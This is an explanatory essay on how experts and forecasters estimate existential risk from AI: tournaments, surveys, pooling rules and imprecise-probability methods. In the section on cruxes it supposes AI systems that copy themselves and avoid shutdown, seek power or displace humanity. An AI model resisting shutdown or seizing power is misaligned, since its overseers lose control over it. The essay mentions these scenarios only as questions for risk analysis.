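From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It released the results the next year in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. The rest were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Participants forecast in four stages, first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

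Forecasting contests normally pay people once the outcome is known, which is impractical when that won't happen until 2100. FRI instead paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. FRI can score those predictions immediately, and it hopes that people who predict others' forecasts well will also forecast the distant future reliably.

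The table gives the median answers. A "catastrophe" here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | about 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

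The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. They considered nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord's table has the reverse order, with engineered pandemics over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His figures also cover collapse and dystopia, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

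Individual estimates varied very widely around these medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each hazard.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. This only weakly supports the lower estimates, because a person can predict what a group believes without knowing whether the group is right.

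Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Some later gave practical reasons in comments on the announcement. One said he had to wait more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. His dozen or so teammates were also mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions.

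### What the first results showed

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and FRI scored the forecasts for them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

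| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI only because they expect all technologies to advance quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations,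 too small to rule out chance.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which such rules predict well. For existential risk, the first rule predicts every year that humanity will survive, and if it were wrong, nobody would be left to record the error.

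So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term estimates deserve more trust, though FRI had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

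Even the outcome of the main question will provide little evidence about which group forecast better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, people who put the risk at 0.38% will have assigned a probability of 99.62% to that outcome, and people who put it at 3% will have assigned 97%. The outcome would therefore favour the first group by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters work together

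In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive form of debate with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community, including Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

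Accounts of the project quote two pairs of figures, which are participants' answers to the same question before and after it. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

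FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. Unlike Ord's, this definition excludes a dystopia in which many people remain alive and productive.

The participants looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would most change their estimates. Most of these would resolve by 2030. FRI illustrates a useful crux with a concerned person whose initial estimate is 25%. She sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average 25%, because someone who expects evidence to lower her estimate on average should lower it now.

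The best crux that both sides shared was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of such abilities. A negative finding would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have progressed for several years without gaining these abilities. Otherwise, the groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were about making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking by AI.

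Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from cases like the arrival of humans on new continents, where many large mammals soon died out.

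The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Besides extinction, this question counted a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the lower threshold as well as the longer period.

### Catastrophes that fall far short of extinction

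A recent survey produced much higher figures for a much shorter period. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the Delphi method, in which the experts revised their answers over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

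In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and Covid-19 killed several times as many. By the figures Carlsmith used, Hurricane Katrina would exceed the financial threshold. To estimate the probability of extinction from these answers, an analyst would also need the chance that such an event goes on to kill everyone, which the experts did not give.

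The 24 risks also overlap. One is "dangerous capabilities", which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another is the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who used AI to make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe that belongs in both categories. Adding up just the 18 highest figures would give at least 180%, which cannot be a probability.

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval reflects how precisely they measured the experts' average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. They acknowledge that their figures summarise beliefs and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They are less careful with the persuasion tournament. They say its forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median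 was about an eighth as high.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI shows how much the threshold for harm matters. Between May and June 2026, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The financial threshold is the same as in the Delphi study, though FRI calls such an event a "major harm event" and reserves "catastrophe" for the death of over 10% of humanity within five years.

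The median expert's answer for a catastrophe of that size depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

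The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. Every figure in the table is conditional on a scenario, so calculating the overall risk would also require the probability of each scenario. Anyone who quotes the 10% figure as the overall risk is assuming that progress will be rapid.

### Who answers the surveys

The most quoted survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, it wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The group's next survey, in December 2024, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,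 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so half of the answers lay outside that wide range.

The increase from 5% to 10% could reflect a small change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of a group say 10% or more and everyone else says 5% or less, the median is at most 5%. If two people in a hundred then move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. One version of the question also had a median of 10% in 2023. Only about a tenth of those invited replied in 2024, so the change could also come partly from who answered.

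Other groups gave much higher figures when asked similar questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University.

| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | 5% | 16.2% |
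| AI researchers, 2024 (1,489 answers) | 10% | 18% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 (59 answers) | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

Selection probably explains much of this. People who think AI poses little danger seldom attend summits or evening talks on existential risk. One critic of the summit survey also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, and had recommended essays supporting those ideas before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

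The persuasion tournament had a milder version of the problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes this movement as wanting to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and increasingly treating AI as an existential threat. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%), and those who stayed may have found the subject more convincing than those who left.

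AI Impacts did more than most to avoid selection bias. It paid respondents, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started answering finished, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Its best evidence against selection bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Committed campaigners therefore cannot have produced the headline figure.

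That answers the charge of bias well, but it also weakens the figure as evidence about the risk. If the median is the same among people who have barely considered the question as among everyone else, it may reflect a common impression that AI is somewhat dangerous more than expertise. AI Impacts itself treats the forecasts as rough estimates, but argues that they are still useful because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

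Knowing how to build AI systems is also different from knowing how to predict their effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also reports that the median date researchers gave for machines that can do everything people can do moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Given that 13-year shift, their forecasts of AI's consequences are probably no more stable.

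Two small surveys from late 2026 found the same wide disagreement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly half of those surveyed expected AI to be good for humanity overall. Someone can hold both views, expecting a good outcome while still seeing a serious chance of a terrible one.

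A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control from AI before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the probability between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought it was low, and some said too little is known to give an estimate. Averaging the estimates leaves out this last group, although their refusal to give one is also an expert opinion.

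### Estimates from well-known individuals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The median LEAP expert gave at most half that chance to a much less deadly event by 2050, even assuming rapid progress.

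Such personal estimates go by the name "p(doom)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several of them:

- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%.
- Elon Musk has said around 20%.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has said 10% to 20%.
- Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no figure but thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

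Some of these people mean extinction, others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and most give no date. Hinton calls such numbers a wild guess based on "gut feeling". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Someone who uses it this way means that the danger is real but that they cannot say how large it is, so multiplying their 10% by eight billion lives would misinterpret the figure.

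Smartmania reports that the non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

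### How the question changes the answer

In one of FRI's experiments, the form of the question mattered more than any difference between groups. When asked for a percentage, the median member of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance. When FRI asked for odds of "1 in" some number and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times smaller. Because FRI switched to odds and added examples at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

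An FRI employee thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants much less, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times weaker could still change the conclusions. Both were guessing, because FRI had not run the experiment on experts.

Percentages can distort even sincere answers. Most people see them used for events such as elections, with chances between 5% and 95%, and 1% is often the smallest number that comes to mind. Rounding up to 1% especially distorts a low median. Suppose 95 people in a group of 100 believe a risk is 1 in 10,000, while the other five believe it is 50%. If the 95 round their answers up to 1%, the mean rises only from 2.5% to 3.5%, but the median rises from 0.01% to 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

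Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about human extinction and permanent disempowerment together, but respondents interpret disempowerment differently, so averaging their estimates mixes answers to different questions. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

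AI experts may rarely mention extinction unless asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers in a British university survey raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. This is compatible with the median of 5% or 10% in the other surveys, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still think that misuse of today's systems deserves more attention.

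Even FRI has misreported an answer because of its question's wording. It asked LEAP's members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which FRI first presented as the probability of that scenario. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records that FRI corrected the text after readers objected. A person could be certain that 23% of the panel will say this and also certain that those members will be wrong. LEAP asks what the panel will say because the scenarios are too vague for anyone else to judge. This makes the question scoreable but also changes what it measures.

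### Combining different answers

Suppose three forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. The ordinary mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. Another way to combine the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 3. Multiplying these together and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.015 to 1, or a probability of 1.5%.

The table shows how the three rules respond to two changes in the group.

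| Rule | Original group | The lowest forecast becomes one in a billion | Two more people say 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 15.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 0.015% | 4.9% |

The mean is right if exactly one forecaster has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. The argument is the same as for two equally likely worlds with different levels of risk. But the highest forecast contributes 25/26.1 of the total, or about 96%, so anyone who uses the mean should have some reason to think that this forecaster is as credible as the others.

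The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members will learn from the same evidence, because it gives the same answer whether they pool their views before or after updating. Suppose they all see a result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each person's odds triple, so the pooled odds triple too, and the pooled probability rises from 1.5% to 4.3%. With the ordinary mean, the order matters. Pooling first and then updating raises 8.7% to 22.2%, but updating first gives a mean of 17.7%.

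The drawback of this consistency is that one extremely confident sceptic can dominate the result, as the middle column of the table shows. A forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever anyone else says. Seven people in the persuasion tournament forecast zero for extinction from AI. An analyst could replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the result depends on which number they choose. In a group of 100 with seven zeros, using one in a quadrillion instead of one in a billion lowers the pooled odds by a factor of about 2.6.

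A median protects against extreme answers in both directions, including those from people who misread the question. It also has the best support from FRI's scoring, where taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. However, FRI scored ordinary short-term questions, on which individual errors often cancel out. Taking the median does not remove errors that most of the group share, and all the forecasters could be underestimating AI for the same reason. The median also ignores how far above it the high answers are. It would stay at 1% if the most worried person raised her estimate from 25% to 90%, even if she was the only one who had studied the subject.

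Forecasts of dates involve even more choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts of the AI Impacts surveys must turn each person's few answers into a full probability distribution and then combine the distributions, using judgement at both steps. Some theorists prefer not to reduce such disagreement to one number, and evidence theory instead gives a lower figure, called Belief, and an upper figure, called Plausibility.

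No pooling rule can correct for a badly chosen group. In the last column of the table, adding two worried people to the group raises the median from 1% to 25%, even though they bring no new evidence about the risk. Anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should also publish the individual answers, how the group was recruited, and the result under each of the other pooling rules.

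## Should an unprecedented event be given a single probability at all?

Pooling forecasts only makes sense if they contain some information about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of extinction from AI contain too little information for a government to act on. Other critics accept that people can be more or less confident that such an event will happen, but think a single number expresses that confidence poorly. They would use a range of probabilities, or separate figures for the evidence on each side.

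### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University imagine a sceptic who asks a forecaster to justify a probability. The forecaster could cite a record of similar cases, known as a reference class, such as a car insurer's accident data. For extinction from AI, people have proposed past animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

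A forecaster can sometimes rely on a tested theory instead. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AI.

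That leaves the forecaster's own judgement as the basis for a probability. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One reason was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

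Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can reveal whether they exaggerate small risks, so a good record may not make up for weak reasons. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the accurate one reliably got a better score under a commonly used scoring rule. This figure assumes that they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough.

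A contest limited to rare events would be faster still. If the second forecaster gave each of 300 events a 1% chance and none happened, 1% would look too high, because there would be only about a 5% chance of such a run if 1% were right. So we can, in principle, detect when a forecaster exaggerates small risks. The lack of a reference class is the harder problem, since a good record on floods or market crashes is weak evidence of good judgement on AI.

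Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, the burden of restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would fall mainly on the companies and users who benefit from them. Officials would have to explain why a speculative future risk justifies the restriction, and if a forecaster cannot explain a number, officials have no explanation to give. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these forecasts in public policy, not to their use by academics or companies.

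Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could apply the same principle to AI companies, which expose everyone to a possible risk without a justification that everyone accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they discuss why estimates might be too high and set aside why they might be too low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented on the essay, that is a claim about the same uncertain quantity and needs as much support as the estimates they reject. Their other recommendation is easier to defend. They say governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

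Even well-founded probabilities can mislead people who are not used to them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then come away with only the vague fears.

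### What people lose by giving no number

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that publicly tracks the accuracy of people's forecasts, published a reply in a personal capacity. Metaculus has an interest in the value of forecasts, but the arguments can be judged separately. One argument is that words are vaguer than numbers. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "very unlikely", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

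The reply also defends forecasts of events without a clear reference class. In December 2021, users of Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 a 34% chance. Their forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can make useful forecasts about an unusual event. But unlike forecasters of extinction from AI, these users knew of earlier invasions, could watch troops gathering on the border and found out within weeks whether they were right.

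Using numbers can also make contradictions visible, as an invented example in the reply unintentionally shows. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack that would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 means the risk today is already at least 1 in 100,000. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called the danger "extremely unlikely".

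Defenders of forecasting also argue that every decision about a risk implies an estimate of its probability, even if the decision-maker refuses to give one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The safeguard is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower.

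This argument gives only limited support to precise estimates. The official only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.1%, and might have rejected the safeguard for a reason unrelated to cost, such as its effect on civil liberties. Rowe and Beard argue in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018) that the precision people need depends on their purpose. An insurer needs an accurate figure, but a government deciding which of two risks to tackle may only need to know which is more likely. They also reject the idea that any number is better than none, because an overconfident estimate can lead to a worse decision than no estimate.

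### Ranges instead of single numbers

Giving a range is one way to avoid false precision. Rowe and Beard cite a study whose 90% confidence range for the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was 0.001% to 7%. If that probability stayed constant, the chance over a century would be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Rowe and Beard warn that officials and journalists often pick the middle or one end of such a range and treat it as the prediction. Others conclude that nobody knows enough about the risk for it to affect policy, but Rowe and Beard think the high upper figure is itself a reason to take the risk more seriously.

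An analyst who has a full probability distribution for the yearly rate can still average it to get one probability. Supporters of imprecise probability instead represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities, called a credal set, without giving weights to its members. Someone might be willing to say only that the probability of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25%. When new evidence arrives, she updates every member of the set by Bayes' theorem. If the evidence is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the range becomes 0.3% to 50%.

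If an analyst represents ignorance by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, the resulting probability depends on how the analyst describes them. Suppose a kind of disaster happens on average once every 100 to 10,000 years, and nobody knows more than that. If every average interval in this range is equally likely, there is a 9% chance that the interval is shorter than 1,000 years. If every yearly rate is equally likely instead, the chance is 91%. Both calculations are meant to represent the same ignorance. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* uses a general version of this problem to argue for credal sets.

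He also describes a choice that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow. But if black also wins in both cases, most would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". No single probability for yellow explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if yellow is less likely than red, and the second only if it is more likely. A person who compares the worst cases can make both choices consistently, because the chance of red is 1/3 while the chance of yellow could be zero, and the chance of "yellow or black" is 2/3 while the chance of "red or black" could be as low as 1/3.

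### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence even when the evidence is too thin to suggest one, because nobody has explained how a range of probabilities should guide action. He imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nobody knows how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

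His argument uses two bets on the same claim, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The person offered the bets knows that she will be offered A and then B, cares only about money, and will not change her opinion about rain in between.

With an exact credence, she would never refuse both bets, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. If her credence is instead the whole range from 10% to 80%, A's expected result runs from a gain of $12.50 at the low end to a loss of $5 at the high end, and B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she may then accept or refuse each bet as she likes, as seems natural, she may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks no rational person would do.

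He considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. She could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, and would no longer have a reason to object to an exact credence. She could become more confident of rain after refusing A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to accept B whenever she has refused A, but Elga objects that B offers her the same money whether she refused A or never heard of it, so the earlier refusal should make no difference.

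Chandler answers that the person offered the bets can judge each option by its worst expected result across her range, as long as she takes her later choice into account. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its worst expected result is a loss of $7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected loss of $5. A certain $5 is better than nothing, so she accepts A and then B. Chandler proves that a person who follows this rule never refuses both bets, whatever her range, if she knows that her beliefs will stay the same and that she will choose rationally later. The rule also avoids Elga's objection to plans, because holding A changes what she would gain from B.

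Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. Elga's argument does count against the more permissive rules for using ranges, some of which let a person refuse both bets even when she looks ahead. Chandler's rule avoids this problem by being very cautious, but critics have shown that it can lead people to turn down free information. Someone who used it to decide whether to pay for protection against a risk of between 0.1% and 25% would also act as if the risk were 25%, whatever the lower end of the range.

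### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

A wide probability range can mean either that experts have strong evidence on both sides or that they have hardly any evidence. Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is meant to distinguish these cases. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in May 2026, proposes using it for AI risk.

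Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side in six is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because four sides either have a star or might have one. Going only by the three visible sides, you would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides, and it would disappear if you could look at them.

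He writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: the support for a catastrophe, the support against it and the remaining ignorance. The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he ignores the third number and divides the support for a catastrophe by the total support on both sides:

*p* = *C*/(*C* + *N*)

where *C* is the support for the catastrophe and *N* the support against it.

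He uses this to reinterpret the disagreement between the sceptical and concerned forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together, whose median estimates were about 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in a catastrophe, although one probability is 250 times the other. They would disagree about the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much is unknown.

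The last column of the table uses a different conversion, associated with Philippe Smets, which divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Opinion | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen sides | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 50% |

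The sceptics' probability is either 0.1% or 25%, depending on the conversion. Lohn's formula is also very sensitive to small changes when there is little evidence on either side. If the concerned group's support for a catastrophe rose from 0.0005 to 0.001, their probability would jump from 25% to 40%. With no evidence at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

The example shows only that the two groups could have the same Belief, and Lohn thinks they probably did not. The reasons the groups gave suggest that each saw more support for its own side. Nobody can work out their real triplets, because the researchers asked for a probability and did not ask about ignorance. Lohn knows of no study that has used Belief and Plausibility for AI risk. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe happening and how strong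 it is against.

Plausibility needs careful interpretation because it is high for anything nobody has evidence against. A secret alien fleet that left no trace would have a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of one, so an official who acted on Plausibility alone would have to treat it as urgent. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large" Plausibility figures that lead to more aggressive policies.

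### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 15% and 20%, and both count the rest as support against it. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, an analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Multiplying the two experts' support for a catastrophe gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and multiplying their support against it gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining nonzero products pair one expert's support for a catastrophe with the other's support against it, and these conflicts add up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

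Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one. The Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and the Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The Belief is 0.03 and the Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

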